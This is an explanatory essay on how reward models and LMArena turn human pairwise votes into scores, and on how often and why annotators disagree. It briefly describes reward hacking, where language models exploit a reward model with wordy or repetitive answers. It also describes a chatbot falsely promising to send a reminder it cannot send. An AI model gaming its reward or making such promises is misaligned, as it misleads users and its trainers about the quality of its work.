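# Conflicting human preferences and the limits of a single reward model for judging subjective AI answers

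## How a reward model turns human choices into a score

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a language model's answers, and it should give higher scores to answers people would like more. Developers fit it to records of people choosing between two answers, then use its scores to train language models and to compare them with one another. Most reward models take in only the prompt and the answer, with no information about who asked, so the same answer to a prompt gets the same score for every user. A model of this kind is called a *general reward model*. This is not a problem for arithmetic, where everyone wants the same answer, but two sensible people may want different bedtime stories or different advice about a quarrel. It is then unclear whose preferences the score reflects.

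### One prompt, two answers, one vote

To produce comparison data, a person reads a prompt and two answers to it, and picks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, explain that this form is practical because people find it far easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and for qualities such as tone or creativity there may be no single ideal answer. Marks out of ten would carry more information, but Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, preferred votes for their public website because it is hard to get many different people to apply the same marking scheme. The record of a vote typically contains the prompt, the winning answer and the losing answer, but not the reason for the choice or how strong the preference was.

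Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations in which 1,500 people in 75 countries talked with 21 language models. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer, and that preference is one row of training data.

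### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from winners and losers to scores, developers need a rule that links the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, long before anyone had a chatbot to rank. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Then

P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)),

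where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

Suppose answer A scores 1.2 and answer B scores 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and sigmoid(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model gives A a 69% chance of winning the vote. Equal scores would give 50%, and a difference of 3 would give about 95%. Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would also give 69%, because the prediction depends only on the difference, so a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself. Scores on different prompts can't be compared either, because adding a constant to the scores of all answers to one prompt leaves the predictions for that prompt unchanged.

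Training runs the formula backwards, from votes to scores. For each pair the loss, which is the penalty that training tries to make small, is

loss = −log P(chosen beats rejected) = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If the person in the example chose A, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If they chose B, it is −log 0.31, or about 1.17. The training algorithm gradually adjusts the reward model's parameters to lower the average loss over all the pairs. A vote for A widens the gap between the two scores and a vote for B narrows it, with a larger effect when the model gave that vote a lower probability. In the example, the effect of a vote for B has a size of 0.69, compared with 0.31 for a vote for A. If 100 people judged this one pair and 69 of them chose A, these effects would cancel exactly and the gap would stay at 0.8. The gap between two scores therefore represents the share of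 people who chose each answer.

Real datasets seldom hold 100 votes on one pair. The reward model has to generalise from many pairs, most of them with a single vote. This requires some grasp of language, so developers start from an existing language model. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe the standard modification in *WorldPM*. Developers remove the last layer, which would normally predict the next word, and replace it with one that turns the network's internal state at the end of the text into a single number. In a seven-billion-parameter model of the LLaMA family, that internal state is a list of 4,096 numbers, according to Liu and colleagues, and the score is a weighted sum of them. Developers usually train the rest of the network along with the new layer.

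### What the scores are for

Reward models are best known for their use in reinforcement learning from human feedback. A language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm also subtracts a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point. This penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a language model trained hard enough to raise its score will produce answers that the reward model scores wrongly. This is called reward hacking. Liu and colleagues mention repetitive, wordy and stylistically overdone answers that score well but that people judge to be poor.

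Best-of-N sampling is a simpler way to use a reward model and needs no further training. The language model writes N answers to the same prompt, and the user receives the one with the highest score. This method also depends on the reward model being right, and a larger N makes it more likely that one of the answers scores well by mistake.

People also use reward models to evaluate language models. To compare two language models, an evaluator can give both the same few hundred prompts, score the answers, and count the wins. The main alternative is an LLM judge, a language model that receives the prompt, the two answers and a written instruction, and returns a verdict. It has no special training on votes for this purpose, so its verdict depends on its general training and the wording of the instruction. An evaluator can try to change the criteria by rewriting that instruction, whereas a general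 reward model doesn't take one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) proposed the method for chatbots and tested it against the choices of 58 experts and thousands of website visitors. The strong models of that year agreed with people more than 80% of the time. The experts agreed with one another about as often, so they too sometimes chose different answers from the same pair.

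The two kinds of evaluator sometimes overlap. Human votes are expensive, so developers sometimes have a language model make the choices and then train a reward model on them. The reward model then inherits the language model's biases.

### Accuracy on held-out pairs

To test a reward model, researchers set aside some of the pairs and train it on the rest. The model gets a held-out pair right if it gives the higher score to the answer the person chose. The share of pairs it gets right is its pairwise accuracy, and guessing would give 50%. An LLM judge can take the same test, using its verdicts instead of scores. Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, held out about a tenth of their data, including 980 pairs from eight topics chosen to test whether a model could handle unfamiliar subjects.

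Accuracy ignores the size of the gap between two scores. A model that scores the chosen answer 1.2 and the other 0.4 gets the same credit as one that scores them 5 and 0.4, although the second gap implies a 99% chance that the chosen answer is preferred. The loss reflects this difference, and Wang and colleagues use it to measure performance on their test pairs. Neither accuracy nor loss is enough to establish how well a reward model will work in training. Once a language model is trained to get high scores, it produces answers unlike those in the original pairs, and Liu and colleagues warn that accuracy on held-out pairs is not enough to show that the scores for these new answers are reliable.

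What counts as right also depends on where the label came from. Wang and colleagues use a benchmark, PPE, that has two kinds of label. In one part, the questions come from tests in subjects such as mathematics, science and programming, and the "chosen" answer matches the known solution or passes the check. In the other part, it is the answer a website visitor voted for.

### How LMArena ranks language models

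That website is LMArena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and has been called Arena since January 2026. A visitor types any prompt, and the site picks two language models and shows their answers without naming the models. The visitor can keep chatting with both before voting. To vote, the visitor picks one of the two answers, calls it a tie, or marks both as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so nobody can judge a model by its reputation, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out. Votes that people cast while the names are visible do not count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. The voter is also the person who wrote the prompt, and usually nobody else votes on that pair of answers.

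The ranking again uses the Bradley–Terry formula, this time with language models as the contestants. Each model gets one score, and the site finds the set of scores that best predicts all the votes together. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss. Chiang and colleagues fix one model's score at zero, since only differences matter. They also give less weight to votes on pairings that the site shows often, because it deliberately shows more contests between closely matched models. The site first used Elo ratings, the chess system in which each game adjusts both players' ratings and recent games count for more. That suits players who improve, but most language models on the site are fixed versions. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a blog post by the group that then ran the site, announced the change to a single fit in which the order of the votes makes no difference.

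On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) listed 427 models and was based on 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with 1,527 points, and Gemini 4 Argon ranked second with 1,520. On the Elo scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so Carbon would win about 51% of votes against Argon with its seven-point lead. The model in fifteenth place, 34 points behind Carbon, would still win about 45% of votes against it.

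An LMArena score is coarser than a reward model's. A reward model scores one answer to one prompt, while LMArena gives a language model a score across everything that visitors happened to ask. Liu and colleagues observe that LMArena's method amounts to treating the gap between two models as the same on every prompt. Neither kind of score accounts for who made the choices.

### Requests with and without a checkable answer

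In the PRISM example, anyone can look up who the president of South Africa was on the day of the question. People may vote for the correct answer, but their votes don't determine which of the two is correct. When an answer can be checked like this, developers can sometimes do without a reward model. In mathematics and programming, an automatic checker can compare the result with the solution or run the code, and return 1 for success and 0 for failure, but it can't judge tone or style.

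LMSYS quotes a prompt from its site's early users that asks for a short scene from a novel in which a "beautiful, wicked lamia" (a serpent-woman of Greek myth) coils around an unlucky, wisecracking adventurer. The scene could be frightening or funny, and it could run to a hundred words or a thousand. A prompt like this is a *subjective request*, meaning that several different answers are acceptable and no fact determines which is best.

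The line between fact and taste is less clear than the two examples suggest. If both models had named Ramaphosa and only one had advised checking a recent source, the choice between them would have been a matter of taste, even though the question was factual. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), an analysis of LMArena data, also found that visitors often vote on problems where their preference doesn't reliably indicate which answer is correct.

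Jia and colleagues collected 10,794 comparisons from LMArena on creative and everyday requests that did not call for technical accuracy. The original voters had named a winner in 78.8% of them. Two annotators then reviewed 50 randomly chosen comparisons and found both answers acceptable in over 92% of them. With such a small sample, the true share could easily be ten points lower. The researchers had also excluded every pair that the voter had marked "both are bad", which must have raised the figure. Still, in most cases the voter seems to have picked one acceptable answer over another rather than spotted a faulty one.

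The Bradley–Terry model handles such a vote just as it handles a vote on the South African president. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends reading the formula as a local approximation to a complicated process of judgement, without supposing that human values really are a single number. That is a fair defence of the formula as a statistical tool, but a general reward model applies the approximation to everyone who types a prompt, and r(A) has no term for who that is. If 31 people in 100 choose the other answer, the fit treats their choices as scatter around a common judgement, and it would return the same gap of 0.8 if those people had a settled taste of their own. General reward models thus assume that an answer has one score, whoever is asking. This assumption is harmless for the name of a president, but for the lamia it holds only if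 readers want roughly the same scene.

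## Disagreement between people: how common it is and where it comes from

Two people disagree when they read the same prompt and the same two answers but pick different winners. Disagreement has four main causes. One person may have made an error, such as missing a false claim or clicking the wrong button. The request may be ambiguous, so they interpret it differently. They may perceive the answers differently, for instance if one finds an answer warm and the other finds it neutral. Or they may perceive the answers the same way but have different priorities. For example, both may see that one answer is shorter and the other more detailed, but only one of them cares much about brevity.

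Developers can reduce errors by paying for more careful work, and a language model can ask the user what an ambiguous request means. People with different priorities would still disagree even if they all read carefully and understood the request the same way. Nobody can separate these causes of disagreement in a dataset with one vote per pair, like LMArena's, because there is no second vote to compare.

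In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotators (the people who label data), Xu and Jurgens (2026) also distinguish systematic from random variation. A difference is systematic if it would appear again when the same people judged more answers of the same kind. Errors can be either systematic or random, but a difference in priorities should be systematic.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, which is the share of cases in which two people make the same choice. In the earlier example, 69 people in 100 preferred answer A. Two people drawn at random from that group would agree 0.69² + 0.31² = 57% of the time, so the agreement rate can be low even when a clear majority prefers one answer. Disagreement also becomes more likely as the number of voters grows. Two voters would split on 43% of pairs of answers like this one, while a group of four would have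 at least one dissenter on 76% of them.

Some agreement also happens by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Expected agreement is how often two people would match if each kept their usual mix of labels but assigned them without regard to the case. If both choose A half the time, they would match on 50% of cases by chance, so observed agreement of 70% gives a kappa of (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. In an extreme example from *PairPref* (2026), two people checked whether 200 pairs of test items met a design requirement, and one accepted all 200 while the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, yet kappa was 0, because someone who accepts every pair would match the other person that often by chance. Kappa is therefore hard to interpret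 when nearly all the labels are the same.

Measured agreement also depends on how a study counts ties. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared pairs of research ideas and could call a pair a tie. Two annotators gave the same verdict in 44.0% of cases and picked opposite winners in 10%. In the rest, one picked a winner and the other called a tie. Agreement is therefore 44% if those mixed cases count as disagreement and 90% if they count as agreement.

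### Two datasets with several votes per pair

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers, mostly to requests from real users. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four annotators, who chose an answer or called a tie and marked whether their favourite was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each judged by three to five annotators, who scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5 rather than comparing the two directly. The paper treated a one-point difference between these scores as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one.

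A pair of answers counts as *diverging* if annotators preferred opposite answers and the preferences were not all slight. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were diverging, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. The order reverses under a stricter count, which includes only pairs where each answer was significantly preferred by at least one annotator: 11% for MultiPref and 15% for HelpSteer2. Neither count is good evidence that one group of annotators was more divided, because the two groups did different tasks.

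Quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its distance on the scale, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. If one person finds A slightly better and another calls a tie, the penalty is 1. If one finds A significantly better and the other finds B significantly better, they are four steps apart and the penalty is 16. On this measure, MultiPref's annotators disagreed only about 27% less than they would have by chance.

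People who download a preference dataset may not see much of this disagreement. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs on which annotators disagreed most, and Zhang and colleagues had to restore them. Many developers also keep only the majority choice before training, so a three-to-one split looks the same as a unanimous vote.

### Ten causes of divergence

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset to find out what people were disagreeing about, and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset to test whether they could apply the list consistently. A pair can have several causes of disagreement, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

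| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous or incomplete request | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal on grounds of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
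| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. In one example, someone asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer went through a list of factors in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depended on the person's taste. Earlier research had found that annotators favour longer answers on average, but individual annotators often disagree about how long an answer should be.

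Ambiguous requests cause a different kind of disagreement. One user wrote, "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One answer described the server in the first person, while the other displayed the program's command prompt and waited for input. Both interpretations are reasonable, and which answer is better depends on what the user meant.

The row for errors covers mistakes in the answers, such as invented facts or broken text. Annotators may disagree about such an answer because some missed the mistake, or because some noticed it but thought it mattered less, so the row does not measure how often annotators were careless.

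Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than annotator error. Their table supports this less firmly than it first appears to, because the researchers inferred the causes from the texts and did not ask the annotators for their reasons. Almost any two answers differ in length or format, and none of the ten categories is for pairs with no visible reason to disagree, so a careless vote would usually be classed as a matter of taste. It would help to know how often the same differences appear in pairs on which all annotators agreed. The researchers also found the causes hard to identify. Their agreement with one another had a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, counting only exact matches between their sets of labels.

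### Perceptions and priorities

The list of causes also doesn't show whether people perceived the answers differently or had different priorities. Two people who disagreed about the necklace answers may both have thought the long one was more informative, but only one may have wanted that much information. Or one may have found the long answer informative while the other found it padded. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to ask about each attribute separately from the overall choice.

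In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale with LLM judges. They took 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public sources and had 21 LLM judges pick the better answer in each pair. In separate queries, each judge then chose which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, including clarity, humour, level of detail and factual accuracy. The judges were not asked whether having more of an attribute was good. LLM judges sometimes favour an answer because of its position, so Cao and colleagues asked each attribute question twice, once with the answers in each order, and kept a comparison only if the judge chose the same answer both times.

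Two of the smallest models mostly chose the second answer regardless of its content, and Cao and colleagues left them out of the main analysis. Pairs of the remaining 19 judges agreed on 91.9% of attribute comparisons when they had chosen the same winner and 85.9% when they had chosen different winners. The drop would probably be much bigger if opposite choices came mainly from opposite perceptions of the answers' attributes.

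Judges sometimes disagreed even when there was no recorded difference in their perceptions. Cao and colleagues looked at cases where two judges had a stable view on at least 20 of the same attributes and agreed on all of them. The judges still chose different winners in 14.5% of these cases.

To estimate each judge's priorities, the researchers fitted a formula much like Bradley–Terry to its overall choices:

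P(judge picks A) ≈ sigmoid(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇).

Here d is +1 if the judge found more of an attribute in A, −1 if it found more in B, and 0 if it gave no stable verdict. The weight w is the priority of that attribute, and b allows for a general leaning towards A or B. Suppose A is more concise, B is more vivid, and b is zero. A judge with weights of 1 for conciseness and 0.4 for vividness would pick A with probability sigmoid(0.6), or about 65%. Swapping the weights lowers this to about 35%, although the judge perceives the same differences.

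Each judge's weights were stable when Cao and colleagues fitted them separately on two halves of the data, with reliabilities between 0.91 and 0.99, where 1 would be perfect. The weights were less similar between judges, with an average correlation of 0.61. For example, one of Google's Gemma models gave more weight to empathy than to correctness, while another gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness. These weights summarise how a judge chooses and need not correspond to anything the model computes internally.

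Differences in perception also matter, and the 85.9% figure overstates how much judges' perceptions agree. It covers only about 22% of the possible comparisons, because both judges had to give a stable verdict. When Cao and colleagues used a single reading of each attribute instead, agreement between judges who picked different winners fell to 69.5%. When cases where judges picked the same winner were included, agreement was no higher on attributes (76.5%) than on overall choices (76.7%). Agreement was also lower on some attributes that strongly affect the choice. Across all 21 judges, those who picked different winners agreed 66.0% of the time on which final answer was more correct and 64.2% of the time on factual accuracy, compared with 91.5% on harmfulness. The best-supported conclusion is that different priorities can cause disagreement by themselves, at least among LLM judges, but how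 much of the disagreement they cause is much less certain.

There is less evidence about people. Seven human raters judged 23 pairs of answers, including 21 on which the LLM judges had been divided. They first chose the better answer and then compared the two on a few attributes. Across those 21 pairs, two raters agreed on average on 57.6% of overall choices and 92.8% of attribute judgments. A 70–30 split on every pair would produce about the same agreement on overall choices.

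In one pair, someone was choosing between two types of KitchenAid mixer. Answer A briefly recommended the type with a lifting bowl because it was sturdier. Answer B recommended the tilting head, with a lively account of a wrist covered in buttercream. All seven raters found A more concise and B more vivid and better at storytelling, but three preferred A, three preferred B, and one did not choose. On another pair, about becoming a morning person, the raters also perceived the answers differently. Four found one answer more insightful, two found the other more so, and one gave no verdict.

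Raters can also agree on the attributes of two answers and still overlook what matters. One user asked for a reminder in 30 minutes to buy milk. The first answer explained that the model had no sense of time and offered instructions for setting an alarm, while the second cheerfully promised to send the reminder. The raters all agreed that the first was more open about its limitations and the second more direct, but three preferred the first and four the second. The split may come partly from an oversight rather than different priorities, because some of the four may not have considered whether the second model could keep its promise, which is a matter of fact.

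Cao and colleagues picked these cases because the differences were easy to inspect, so the percentages do not show how often people in general share perceptions. The order of the questions may also have affected the results, since a rater who has already chosen an answer may judge its attributes in a way that fits the choice.

### Differences across people and countries

Larger studies have examined whether preferences follow a person's values or country. One is *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), the source of the question about South Africa's president. It contains 8,011 conversations between participants and models. Participants first completed a survey, then wrote their own prompts and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers encouraged them to raise subjects that reflected their values or that people in their community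 would argue about.

In the survey, people largely agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. They were divided on whether it was important for a model to reflect their own values, with an average rating of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

Model rankings also varied by region. Compared with the overall ranking, Llama-7b fell seven places among participants in Asia, and Mistral-7b rose seven places among those in Africa. Part of this may be chance, as Kirk and colleagues found that rankings based on 100 people were noisy. People in different places also asked about different things. To allow for this, the researchers looked at groups of nearly identical prompts. In one group, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked some version of "Does God exist?". Individuals differed in which answers they liked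 even when their questions were nearly the same.

In the US sample, even the most popular model would be a person's top choice only about 45% of the time if it appeared beside three others picked at random, compared with 25% expected by chance. Participants were English-speaking online workers, disproportionately white, Western and educated, so the results may understate the variation among all users. The emphasis on controversial topics may overstate it.

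*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) used everyday requests instead, such as travel tips and help with writing. It surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 prompts with four answers to each. One was a language model's default answer, one was balanced, and two leaned towards opposite ends of a scale of values. The two main scales came from research on the World Values Survey, an international study of attitudes. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to individual self-expression.

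Preferences varied widely within every country. Most people were near the middle of both scales, but many leaned clearly towards one end. These scales explained little of the variation between countries, so knowing that someone is French or Indian would not have helped much in predicting their choice on these prompts. Xu and Jurgens likewise say that membership of a demographic group does not reliably predict how an individual will judge. Some of the variation within countries must be chance, because each person's position on a scale is based on only a handful of choices.

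Zhang, Milli and colleagues also found that ordinary datasets may understate disagreement, because people can only disagree about the answers they see and language models tend to write similar ones. Suppose someone writes that they are struggling with a loss. One reader may want an answer that draws on their faith and another a secular one, but if all the answers are secular, their votes will not show the difference. When the researchers sampled four answers from the same model in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included an answer with traditional values. The figure rose to 60% when they told the model to write all four answers together and make them represent diverse values.

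They used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, which shows how opinion divides much better than four votes can.

### How much of it is carelessness?

A sceptic could argue that these numbers mostly reflect hurried work. Annotators often read hundreds of pairs for modest pay, and Xu and Jurgens cite research in which people gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. People who contradict themselves that often would be expected to disagree with each other too.

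Having the same person judge the same pair of answers twice tests how consistent their preferences are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their judgments after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, so the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower.

Taken at face value, that result is a serious problem for anyone who treats every disagreement as a difference in taste. Suppose everyone has the same favourite in each pair but picks it only 80% of the time. A person would then repeat a choice 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, as in the experiment, and two different people would agree equally often. Four annotators would not all agree on 59% of pairs, even though their tastes were identical. This much random variation alone could therefore produce a figure like MultiPref's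 39%. Disagreement shows that tastes differ only if people disagree with each other more often than they contradict their own earlier choices. Researchers can seldom check this because, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out, the widely used datasets rarely have the same person rate the same answer twice.

Some PRISM participants did rate the same answer twice, and some of their scores are hard to justify. One participant gave 87 points one time and 54 another to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Another gave 47 points and then 1 to an answer that merely repeated the prompt. The researchers examined a set of these inconsistencies and attributed only one to a real change in preference. However, they had selected cases where the scores differed, so this does not show how common such inconsistencies are.

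Careful readers can also choose at random. In *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024), three people sorted 150 pairs of answers from six datasets and judged 26 of the pairs to be paraphrases of each other. An attentive reader has little basis for choosing between two versions of the same answer, and might well choose differently next time.

Carelessness explains disagreement less well when the disagreement is strong or follows a pattern. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that choices marked "much better" were more consistent than those marked "slightly better", and used only the stronger ones to test its models. The stricter counts from MultiPref and HelpSteer2, 11% and 15%, are therefore better evidence of real differences than the headline figures, although a few of those strong votes will also be mistakes. Random clicking would not produce stable habits of judgment.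 Xu and Jurgens cite several studies that found such habits in individual annotators, and one in which moral values affected judgments of offensiveness more than geography or culture did.

In Community Alignment, annotators went through training and attention tests, and explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. One preferred an answer about children because it recognised that "each child develops at their own pace". An explanation like this at least shows that the annotator read the answer, although people can make up a reason after choosing. A single vote is weak evidence of anyone's lasting taste, especially if it records a slight preference between similar answers. But when several people strongly prefer opposite answers, or the same division returns across many prompts, more careful annotators would probably still disagree.

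## Contradiction: the same quality preferred in one case and rejected in another

A contradiction appears when the longer answer wins in one pair and the shorter answer wins in another, whereas a disagreement is between two people judging the same pair. Contradictions can occur even when what people want stays the same. Suppose a reader gives brevity a weight of 1 and correctness a weight of 3, in a formula like the one Cao and colleagues fitted to LLM judges. If both answers are correct, the reader picks the shorter one with probability sigmoid(1), or about 73%. If only the longer answer is correct, the same weights lead the reader to pick it with probability sigmoid(3 − 1), or about 88%.

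Choices *contradict* each other about an attribute if more of it makes an otherwise equal answer more likely to win in one group of comparisons and less likely to win in another. In the formula, the attribute would need a positive weight for one group and a negative weight for the other. Each group also has to be large enough to show a pattern, because a single odd vote may be a mistake.

Opposite weights can arise in four ways. Two people may have opposite criteria, with one always wanting a short answer and the other a long one. One person's criterion may depend on the topic or setting, so someone who likes brief emails and detailed tutorials can still be following a consistent rule. A person may also choose differently when the question takes another form, such as when they score two answers separately instead of picking one. Finally, one dataset's labels may favor a quality that another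 dataset's labels disfavor, because different people judged different answers under different instructions.

We could conclude that one person's judgments conflict only if they changed with the form of the question. The source of the change also matters for training. A general reward model takes the prompt as input, so it can learn to give high scores to brief emails and detailed tutorials, but it can't learn which of two people is asking.

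### Winning and losing criteria on LMArena

Jia and colleagues looked for contradictions in their LMArena comparisons, where voters had usually picked one acceptable answer over another. LMArena doesn't record voters' reasons, so the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o suggest some. It received the prompt and both answers, analysed their strengths and weaknesses, and wrote separate criteria that could explain a preference for each answer. The criteria had to be general and leave out details from the particular answers.

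This produced 95,511 different criteria. About 52% concerned content, 26% style, 13% structure and fewer than 1% logic. Many conflicted, such as concise versus elaborate, formal versus informal, and specific versus broad.

The researchers sorted the criteria into a winning set and a losing set, according to which answer the voter had chosen, and tested whether the two sets differed in meaning. An embedding model turned each criterion into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to criteria with similar meanings. K-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of compact groups, then split the criteria into two clusters. If voters mostly wanted the same things, the winning criteria might fall in one cluster and the losing criteria in the other.

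The Adjusted Rand Index measures how well two ways of sorting the same items match. Take any two criteria. The two sortings agree about them if both put them in the same group or both put them in different groups. The Rand index is the share of all such pairs on which the sortings agree, and the adjusted version corrects for chance in the same way as kappa:

ARI = (Rand index − expected Rand index) / (1 − expected Rand index).

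Jia and colleagues got 0.001, on a scale where 1 means the sortings are identical and 0 means they match no better than chance.

The index drops quickly as the match weakens. With many items and equal-sized groups in both sortings, it equals (2p − 1)², where p is the share of items that fall in the matching group. A 70% match gives 0.16, and a 60% match gives 0.04. A value of 0.001 corresponds to a match of about 52%, compared with 50% from guessing.

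Jia and colleagues conclude that people have no unified preferences on subjective requests, but the clustering supports a narrower claim. K-means divides the criteria where they differ most, which may be in subject matter. One cluster could hold criteria for stories and poems, while the other holds criteria for practical advice. Each would then contain similar numbers of winning and losing criteria, even if nearly every voter preferred vivid stories and practical advice. A more direct test would be to train a classifier to predict whether a criterion came from the winning side, given the wording of the criterion and its prompt.

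The method also guarantees opposing criteria, because GPT-4o had to argue for both answers in every comparison. General reward models pick the voter's choice on these comparisons more often than chance, so winning answers must have something in common. The result does rule out a simple global split, in which the largest difference among the criteria is between those that favor winning answers and those that favor losing ones. It doesn't show that any voter is inconsistent, because the analysis doesn't track individual voters across comparisons.

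### Preferences that depend on the topic

If subject matter explains some of the mixing, people should want different things from different kinds of request. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) examined this in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, using 18,319 English comparisons from an earlier LMArena release. They told GPT-4o which answer had won and had it list preferences that could explain the choice. After merging similar entries, they reduced 4,469 different preferences to 21 categories, which covered more than 89% of them.

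The mix of categories varied by topic. For questions about computer science and AI, the main ones were accuracy, clarity, thoroughness and conciseness, while humour and engagement hardly appeared. In the arts and humanities, engagement, originality and humour came up much more often, and accuracy and conciseness less often than average. The meaning of a category could also vary by topic. For programming questions, a preference for concise answers often meant a preference for short code as well as a short reply.

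These counts show which attributes mattered for each topic, but not that any weight changed from positive to negative. Humour may just be irrelevant to most programming questions, which would give it a weight near zero. The people who asked about art may also have differed from those who asked about code. The reasons are still a language model's guesses. As a check, 50 people each looked at 20 comparisons and selected explanations for the recorded choice. They selected GPT-4o's explanation more than 70% of the time, but they were also explaining someone else's choice.

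### Finding attributes without guessing the reasons

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead use several steps to work out how the answers differ before looking at the votes.

They convert each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers, and subtract B's list from A's. The resulting list represents how the two answers differ, but its individual numbers have no clear meaning. A *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network, is trained to summarise this list in 32 numbers called features and reconstruct the list from them. Only about four of the features can be non-zero for a typical pair. This limit encourages each feature to represent one recurring difference, such as the use of emojis. A positive value means that A has more of it, and a negative value means that B does.

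To name each feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs with large values of that feature and describes how the answers differ. A smaller model then uses only that description to label 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature if these labels correlate with its values more strongly than chance would explain. On average, about 20 of the 32 features passed this test.

The votes come in only at the last step. For each feature, the researchers fit the formula

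P(A wins) = sigmoid(α + βz + γℓ),

where z is the value of the feature and ℓ is the difference in word count. The coefficient β works like the weights in the earlier formula, and γ accounts for length, so that a feature doesn't get credit merely for appearing in longer answers. They then convert β into an average change in win rate. This is a correlation, and people may be responding to something else that usually accompanies the feature.

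The features explain preferences better in some datasets than in others. On LMArena, they predicted votes almost as well as a reward model given the full answers, with an AUC of 0.700 against 0.716, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic built to train a helpful and harmless assistant, the scores were 0.587 and 0.789, so the features left out much of what its annotators responded to.

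Some annotators in Community Alignment had explained their choices, which allowed another test. Movva and colleagues had a language model compare 5,000 explanations with the features active in each pair. The explanation matched at least one of the four most active features in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features.

### Datasets with opposite labels

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after filtering out requests with objectively correct answers. The datasets are hard to compare directly because each has its own set of features. To compare five of them, Movva and colleagues had a language model judge the same general attributes in 10,000 pairs from each, then estimated each attribute's effect on the win rate as before.

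Several effects changed direction between datasets. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone helped on LMArena but had the largest negative effect of any attribute in the comparison in PRISM. Reddit users favoured answers that took a critical stance, while Community Alignment annotators disliked them.

Reddit differs from the others in setting as well as in its users' sense of humour. The answers there are comments by people, and the winner is the comment with more upvotes. The researchers used only pairs in which the winner had at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the loser. A joke that entertains a crowd may be annoying in a private conversation with a chatbot, even to someone who upvoted it. The labels do conflict, but the conflict could come from the setting as much as from differences between people.

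Preferences conflict most sharply over refusals. On LMArena, refusing lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points, the largest effect that Movva and colleagues found there. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, the losing answer had typically refused a toxic request, while the winning answer often contained unsafe content. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, answers that went along with a violent or illegal request had a win rate 14 points lower than those that refused.

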